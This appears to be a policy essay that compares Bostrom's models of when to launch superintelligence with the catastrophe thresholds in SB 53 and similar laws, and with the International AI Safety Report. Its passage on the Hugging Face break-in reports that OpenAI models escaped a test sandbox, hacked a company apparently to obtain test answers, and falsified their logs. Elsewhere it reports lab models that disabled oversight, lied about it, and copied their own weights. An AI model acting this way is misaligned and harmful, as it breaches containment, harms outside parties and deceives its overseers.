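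People who accept fanaticism reply that every alternative has strange consequences too. Anyone who refuses to let tiny probabilities dominate must at some point turn down a vastly larger benefit because it is very slightly less likely. The objection is also less relevant to AI if the risk is several percent and governments could noticeably lower it, since their decision wouldn't involve a tiny probability. But ordinary harms such as job losses would still be negligible by comparison, because with 10^16 lives at stake, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves 10 trillion lives on average.

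### Lasting harms short of extinction

*Beyond Existential Risk* also challenges maxipok from within the impersonal view, by arguing that other changes could last as long as extinction. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes the expected value of the future by

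(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the benefit of making existential catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. Maxipok is based only on the first. In the paper's example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the world government does more harm than good, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

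Maxipok works if almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as it can be. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes this as an implicit assumption of the rule. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a civilisation could remain mediocre indefinitely, for example because an immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care.

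Some harms that don't threaten humanity's survival can therefore have astronomical weight too. If AI permanently concentrates power in a few hands, even a small loss in each later century adds up to an enormous one. A clerk's lost income has no such effect unless it contributes to a lasting change like this. The argument requires showing that a change will persist for millions of years, which is about as hard as showing that extinction risk will fall and stay low.

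### The case from present people

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need to count future generations to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think the argument from astronomical value goes too far, because it implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices for even small reductions in risk. A democratic government could not adopt such a policy. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead and expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much.

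The basic arithmetic resembles Jones's. At $10 million per life, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance that all 330 million Americans die is worth $3.3 trillion. Ordinary harms can be comparable in size to extinction risk on this scale, as they can on his. The expectation that ordinary analysis would achieve almost as much safety is plausible if a few relatively cheap measures provide most of the available protection, but nobody has shown this for AI.

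In this argument, safety costs only money. If safety also requires delaying a technology that could save lives, a calculation that counts only people now alive can favour taking the risk.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

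His simplest model has only two options, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

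(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97%.

The same formula gives the break-even risk for other life expectancies. The right-hand column shows the break-even risk if life after the launch is also twice as good as before.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% |
| 400 years | 90% | 95% |
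| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high. He also assumes that everyone who survives the launch receives the treatment. If survivors had only a 1% chance of receiving it and otherwise lived another 40 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 25%.

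### When to launch

Waiting could make superintelligence safer, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the death rate after it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than this, the best time to launch is now. The table shows some results of the formula.

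| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

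The falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 50% risk to 45%. Long waits are best when research progresses at an intermediate speed. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

In this model, when the risk is around 10%, lowering it by one percentage point justifies a delay of about five and a half months. In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, which counted future people, a reduction of one percentage point justified a delay of more than 10 million years.

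Valuing distant years less than near ones usually makes waiting more attractive, since most of the benefit of a launch comes centuries later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best wait from 8.8 to 15.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 5.7 years, because waiting then postpones a better life as well as a longer one. Making the later life thousands of times better has a limited further effect, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

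Bostrom then allows for the diminishing value of extra years, so that ten more years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He uses a standard formula with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26, typical in health economics, so the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. In the simple model, this lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%.

That is a small change, and the parameter may be too low for a decision like this. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone with a parameter of 0.26 would also refuse that bet, but would accept up to a 40% chance of death for the same gain, if future years are not discounted. Health economists normally study much smaller changes in lifespan, so their estimates may be a poor guide to gambles for 1,400 years.

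A more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between its arrival and its full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to advance especially quickly in the first weeks or months after AGI arrives, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. Progress then slows as they solve the easier problems. In many versions of this model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up development to reach this period sooner can even be worthwhile.

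He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. He assumes that the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and that researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so more dangerous systems fail more often. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, rather than fix a date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

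Bostrom summarises his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving development to military projects or less cooperative countries.

### Who would gain from an early launch

People's interests conflict in ways the averages don't show. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years for someone with 40 years left to live. By the same formula, it is almost 13 years for a young person with 60 years left, while an old person with eight years left should prefer an immediate launch. Poorer people also have more reason to accept the risk, as in Jones's model of growth, and so do people who are miserable.

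Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since benefits to the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. The result depends on who counts as worse off. If someone who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, the young have the stronger claim and the best launch date is much later.

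Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view, arguing that people may undervalue extra years in old age only because they expect to be ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years, or that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get them.

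### Objections to the 2026 paper

In a preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that finding the best timeline "all things considered" must include other important factors. In the discussion that followed, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he does not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a bloc in a "moral parliament".

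The mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think such disclaimers are enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that certain assumptions imply that it should. He blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

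Bostrom replies that philosophers often examine one position at a time, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. He also argues that governments are closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy, but it is less reassuring if, as Häggström fears, policymakers remember the surgery analogy without its assumptions.

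Häggström also objects that the paper counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Many living people want humanity to continue after their deaths, and a QALY doesn't measure that wish. Bostrom considers concern for relatives, but he expects people's wish to protect their children to roughly balance their wish to save their parents. His analysis leaves out concern for people not yet born.

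Even a small departure from the person-affecting view, out of concern for the future, can halve the risk of extinction. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching after 8.8 years gives people a life expectancy of 774 years and a 32% chance of extinction. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%.

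Häggström also complains that the paper does not discuss consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. The surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, since surgeons need a patient's permission to operate. A supporter of early launch could answer that people who will die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either.

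Other critics point to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that exchange monstrous, and if humanity's survival has any value of its own, the gamble with everyone's lives is even worse. Bostrom replies that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress, and that the exchange would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. Both are good reasons to reject the exchange, but the model doesn't account for either.

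Critics also say that superintelligence isn't the only alternative to death within decades, since medicine might extend lives without it. Bostrom agrees that this could matter a great deal. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most people now alive could then expect to survive the wait. He carefully models different rates of safety progress, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

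### Where other AI harms enter the calculation

The 2026 models include some harms that fall short of extinction, mainly by raising the death rate before launch. Bostrom mentions bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and major wars that systems close to AGI might help cause. All of these make waiting more dangerous, so they are reasons to launch earlier. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, doubling the death rate shortens the best wait in the basic timing model from 9.4 to 4.3 years. Bostrom finds a fairly modest effect in the more detailed model.

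He also lists recession and a drift towards totalitarian control among the possible side effects of a pause, but doesn't quantify either. Unemployment could enter the calculation by lowering the quality of life before launch. People would then have less to lose, which would also favour launching sooner.

Bostrom's models leave out almost all harms after the launch. In them, life after a successful launch can be better or worse than life today, but never worse than death. Critics fear that a few powerful people could use obedient AI systems to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of the outcomes without extinction were as bad as the other half were good, the average gain would be zero and no launch would be worthwhile.

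The probability of doom also covers only extinction. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe by his definition, but in these models it counts only if it shortens people's lives or makes them worse.

Lost jobs count for little in this calculation, even though it excludes future people. The comparison assumes that AGI is ready to launch, that the risk is 10%, and that waiting would not reduce it. In the timing model without discounting, a delay of less than two hours deprives the world's population of as many expected years of life as the 50 million QALYs that the 100 million clerks lose. With a 3% discount rate, the equivalent delay is just under four days. Bostrom mentions laws that make it harder to lay off workers, but only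 as something that could slow AI development. On these figures, a law that saved all 100 million jobs but delayed the launch by a week would do more harm than good.

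## Laws that define catastrophe by deaths or dollars

American states call an AI risk catastrophic if the harm could exceed a set number of victims or a set sum of money. These thresholds are easier to put into law than a calculation like Bostrom's, because no court could check how many people might live over the next billion years. California was the first state to use them, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

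The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced AI model will help to cause "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
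- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information already public. It also excludes falls in share value, such as the start-up losses that led one Delphi participant to rate power centralisation "severe".

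A company's duties under SB 53 depend on its size, not on how dangerous its models are. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally every three months must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the revenue threshold.

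### Similar rules elsewhere

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and then amended it to resemble California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. A comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, finds that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

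Illinois followed in July with SB 315, whose definition is "virtually identical" according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier text, the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts these audits in 2028 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027.

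OpenAI's threshold is much higher. The company's policy for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a definition that dates from April 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the document, but in September OpenAI still used it to classify its new model, Astra. An accident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but would fall short of severe harm under OpenAI's. The company says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

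The European Union's AI Act sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. It regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI models, meaning risk that comes from their most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which has no equivalent on California's list.

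| Rule | People | Money | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | same | same | $20 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | same | same | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions in economic damage | about $100 million |
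| EU AI Act, systemic risk | no number | no number | none |

### What the numbers imply

Each price in the table is the money threshold divided by the number of people. None of the lawmakers or companies proposed these prices. OpenAI's is based on reading "thousands" as 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion. Other readings of those words give prices from about $22 million to $450 million.

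An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. With the same $1 billion threshold for property damage, that implied a value of $10 million per death, which matches the value of a statistical life that American agencies commonly use. Lawmakers then halved the number of people to 50 but kept the $1 billion, doubling the implied value to $20 million. If a life is valued at $10 million, the law now applies to deaths at a loss of $500 million, half the loss it requires for property.

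By contrast, the severity table in the Delphi study equates each death with only $100,000 in losses at the bottom of its top level. California's threshold is also low by the table's standards. Fifty-one deaths would be "substantial", the middle of the five levels, and a loss of just over $1 billion would be "severe".

SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries equally. An incident that seriously injures 51 people, all of whom recover, counts as much as one that kills 51.

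### One line in place of a scale

A threshold sorts risks into two groups. If L is the loss a risk could cause and T is the threshold, the rule is

covered if L > T, and otherwise not covered.

How far L exceeds T makes no difference. In these invented examples, each risk comes from a single incident with one of the listed causes:

| Risk | Expected loss | Covered by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $900 million in damage | $90 million | no |
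| 1% chance of $1.1 billion in damage | $11 million | yes |
| 1% chance of extinction, at $10 million per life | $800 trillion | yes |

The uncovered risk has eight times the expected loss of the smaller covered one. The expected loss from extinction is over 70 million times that from the $1.1 billion accident, yet a developer must describe, assess and mitigate both under the same provisions. The table also assumes that a 1% chance is "material", since SB 53 specifies how large a catastrophe must be but gives no minimum probability.

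Treating all harms above the threshold alike spares lawmakers from having to agree on how bad extinction is. Posner's low estimate of its cost, $600 trillion, is 600,000 times California's $1 billion threshold. A developer's legal duties would be the same if the right figure were 40 times higher, or infinite. Lawmakers only have to decide how many deaths are equivalent to how many dollars at the threshold, rather than at every level of harm, as a scale would require.

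SB 53 mostly leaves developers to decide how much effort each covered risk deserves. They must explain in their frameworks how they identify dangerous capabilities, and the frameworks "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The legislature's findings mention care proportional to the scale of the risk, but no provision sets out what that requires. Penalties vary with the severity of the violation, but the cap is $1 million for any violation, a thousandth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic.

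OpenAI's definition has a similar problem. The company says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". A high bar keeps lesser risks from competing for attention, but it can't make attention proportionate among the risks above it, because it treats a disaster that kills 5,000 people and one that kills everyone as the same kind of harm. An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, at least stated that catastrophic risk "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

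### Large harms outside the definition

The million unemployed software engineers in the Delphi participant's example would together lose 100 times California's threshold, but SB 53 doesn't cover their loss. Even if a court treated the lost wages as property, the layoffs would be many separate decisions by employers and wouldn't fit any of the causes the law lists.

The single-incident condition can also exclude harms with a listed cause. If an autonomous AI system commits 100,000 thefts of $50,000 each, the victims lose $5 billion, but each theft is far too small to count on its own. A prosecutor might argue that the whole campaign was one incident, and the case could depend on that argument because SB 53 doesn't define where an incident begins and ends. A chatbot whose bad medical advice kills ten people a week, or 520 a year, would more clearly fall outside the law, because the deaths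 would not occur in a single incident and bad medical advice is not a listed cause.

California's legal definition of catastrophe covers many disasters that humanity would easily survive, but it leaves out some existential risks. For example, a permanent dictatorship established without bloodshed might not meet the law's threshold for deaths or for dollars. If the AI systems that keep it in power obey their users, it also doesn't involve the loss of control that the law describes.

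### Where the law puts ordinary harms

Other laws cover many of the smaller harms. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. California has separate laws on deepfakes, children's online safety and automated decision-making, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

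The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm, but under separate headings. Alongside its rules on systemic risk, it lists "high-risk" uses, which include AI systems that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, who gets credit, and who is admitted to a school. Companies that build such systems will have to manage the risks and enable a person to oversee the results. These duties depend on what the system is for, with no minimum number of victims, so they apply even if it has never harmed anyone.

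This arrangement means no official has to weigh an unfair dismissal against a death under the Act. It also leaves a gap between the two headings. The high-risk list covers a company that uses AI to choose which clerks to dismiss, but not one that replaces all 10,000 of its clerks with AI that does their work well. The rules on systemic risk don't cover that second company either, unless the harm spreads far enough to affect society as a whole. Governments mostly deal with these job losses through employment law and unemployment benefits, whatever technology caused them.

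### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had also confined them to an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part.

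This is close to what people who worry about loss of control have in mind, but it did little measurable damage:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A cause listed in SB 53 | yes, an autonomous cyberattack and probably an evasion of control |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | no, nobody was hurt |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | no sign of a loss on that scale |
| OpenAI's threshold for severe harm | nowhere near |
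| A risk named in the EU's Code of Practice | yes, cyber offence and arguably loss of control |

SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that fall short of a catastrophe. It defines four types of critical safety incident. Two require only one death or bodily injury, caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

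Sources disagree about whether the break-in met these conditions. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, interpreted the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exclusion applies only to tests meant to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, and thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy.

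On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month, outside investigators published a report on the attack. According to Mission Local, the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception more plausible than it was when Snow spoke or when Arnold and Llerena wrote, but it doesn't establish whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, which is a judgment about future attacks.

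Even a mandatory report might have given the state very little information. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI had already voluntarily published more than that. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, such as how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

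### Is a fixed line worth having?

The main argument for a fixed line is that companies can tell in advance what the law requires and courts can tell when someone has broken it. Hochul objected to the first RAISE Act on similar grounds. California's legislature wanted "standardized, and objective reporting", and it told the officials who review which models and developers SB 53 covers to prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An agency that received thousands of reports of minor failures might well overlook an important one.

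These are good reasons for a threshold in computing power or revenue, which a company can look up, but weaker reasons for one in future deaths. A prosecutor can count the victims after an accident, but most duties under SB 53 concern accidents that haven't happened. To judge whether its new model creates a catastrophic risk, a developer has to predict how many people the model might harm. Two honest experts could make very different predictions, and setting the legal threshold at 50 doesn't reduce their disagreement.

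Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the bar is too high for a duty as light as sending a short report. If companies have to report only incidents with deaths or enormous damage, the government will mostly learn what it could have read in the news. They would require companies to report unexpected events and security failures, especially those that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and would keep the narrower categories for more burdensome duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for later laws. That purpose strengthens the case for a lower bar, because near misses are useful evidence and the harm thresholds exclude most of them.

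Expected loss supports the same conclusion. Suppose that preparing a report costs a company $50,000. The report is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-20,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster. A rule that stopped the company from training its next model for a year might cost billions, so it would need a much greater chance of preventing harm to be worthwhile. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to suit both reporting requirements and limits on training. SB 53 partly reflects this, because it protects employees who warn the authorities of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no accident has happened.

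A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessment, the company has a reason to make the assessment less rigorous or skip it. They suggest minimum requirements for assessments, and periodic reports that would let companies deal with an emergency before reporting it. The state would also need staff who could understand the reports.

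Another objection is that a precise line can reassure people too much. Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom argued that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which also covers only models above a threshold in computing power. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

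Newsom's office responded to such criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires an annual review, but only of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which stay the same unless the legislature changes them on its own initiative.

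OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This definition depends on what a model does, with no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so it would cover the July break-in. It would still exclude a model that escaped its developer's control without threatening anyone else's confidential data.

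## The International AI Safety Report: listing risks without ranking them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes eight risks, from fraud to loss of control, without ranking them by importance. By only describing the risks, it avoids equating some number of deaths with some number of dollars, which even a legal threshold does.

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the series to get a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, which came out in February 2026, and over 100 experts contributed. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The 29 include China and India but not the United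 States. The panel gave technical feedback, and the writers decided the content.

The International AI Safety Report says it "does not make specific policy recommendations". But it also says governments started the series so that institutions could act on the risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". To do that, institutions need at least a rough idea of both.

| Heading | Risks |
|---|---|
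| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | effects on the labour market; effects on human autonomy |

These headings group risks by how they arise, not by how severe they are. "Malfunctions" includes both a chatbot that invented a reduced fare for bereaved passengers and the possible extinction of humanity. "Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread AI use, whereas EU law uses the word for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

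Neither the executive summary nor the introduction ranks the eight risks or discusses whether anyone should. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It focuses on these because scientists understand them least, not because they matter most, and it leaves the broader harms to other bodies, such as a UN scientific panel. A minister who read only the 2026 edition could easily assume that the risks it lists are the most important ones.

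### Jobs and loss of control side by side

| | Labour market | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | surveys of AI use, workplace experiments, employment data | laboratory tests, theory |
| Mildest expert view | modest effects, with new jobs replacing lost ones | the scenarios are implausible |
| Gravest expert view | much lower wages and employment | human extinction |
| Main source of disagreement | whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear | how capable future systems will be, how they will behave, and where people will deploy them |

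Researchers can already measure some effects of AI on work. In most workplace experiments, it raised productivity by 15 to 30%. Studies of employment found no overall effect but some decline among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI could affect around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. This figure measures exposure, meaning AI could do or assist with some of a job's tasks, so it doesn't show how many jobs will disappear.

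For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues rely heavily on experiments in artificial settings. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, a model copied what appeared to be its own weights to new servers. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for an actual loss of control: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and operate where they have the opportunity to do so. They don't assign numbers to these conditions, whereas Growiec and Prettner multiplied the probabilities of similar steps to get a probability of extinction.

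The International AI Safety Report concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems could not cause a loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face took place seven months after that cut-off. The break-in doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, but it did happen outside a laboratory.

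The key findings give no overall probability for either risk. They describe what "some" experts think and what "others" think, but not how many hold each view. Suppose some experts put the chance of extinction at zero and the rest put it at 10%. If one in ten experts is in the worried group, the average estimate is 1%, and if half are, it is 5%. The same wording would describe both cases, even though the expected loss is five times as high in the second.

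The two disagreements also have a common cause. Someone who expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything has more reason to worry about both jobs and loss of control than someone who expects it to stay well short of human ability. New evidence that AI is improving quickly should raise estimates of both risks, and may not change which looks greater. The report does include forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, so its writers don't object to uncertain numbers in general.

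### Reasons not to rank

Bengio and colleagues don't argue against ranking, but their introduction gives one reason not to rank, which is that the evidence is uneven. They describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. If a ranking put unemployment third and loss of control fourth, readers would not see that years of data supported the position of unemployment and mostly conjecture supported that of loss of control. A confidence rating beside each position would help, so uneven evidence is a better argument for ranking carefully than for not ranking at all.

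Unprecedented events are harder to assess because there are no past cases to count. Expert estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore vary so widely that hardly any of the experts would believe the average.

A ranking can also hide the value judgments behind it. In the Delphi study's results with mitigation, for example, equating a death with a different dollar amount could have put misalignment above unemployment, but a reader who sees only the ranking won't know that.

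The most fundamental objection is that the harms differ in kind, so there may be no common unit for them. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Suppose that either a million office workers in a country permanently lose their occupations to AI, or a faction uses AI to rig every election there for 20 years while everyone keeps their job. Someone could know exactly what each outcome would be like and still be unable to say which is worse.

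Most people who can't decide which of the two outcomes is worse probably don't consider them equally bad. If they did, sparing 1,000 of the workers would lead them to judge unemployment the lesser evil, but most would probably remain undecided.

Incommensurable harms are different from harms that are merely hard to measure. Nobody may know which of two heatwaves killed more people, but there is a true answer, and better records might reveal it. If lost occupations and rigged elections are incommensurable, no amount of information about them would show which is worse.

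The test with the 1,000 workers isn't conclusive, though. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier still won't know after taking a handkerchief out of one, even though both have definite weights. Likewise, people who hesitate over the workers and the elections may be unsure of their own values, rather than facing values that can't be compared.

Even incommensurable harms can sometimes be easy to rank. Extinction would end every life, job and election, so it is worse than mass unemployment by all three standards. But weighing a small chance of extinction against certain job losses requires deciding how much each harm counts relative to the other, and if they are incommensurable, there may be no correct answer.

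### Budgets rank risks anyway

The usual reply is that governments have to divide their money between these risks, so they rank them whether or not a scientific report does. Suppose £1 million spent on retraining would save 100 people's occupations, and the same sum spent on testing AI systems would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which saves eight lives on average. A minister who chooses the retraining has treated a life as worth less than 12.5 occupations. She may never have thought about the choice in those terms, and might be horrified if she did.

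If this is right, scientists who leave the risks unranked pass the value judgment to officials, who often know less about the risks and may never state the rate they used.

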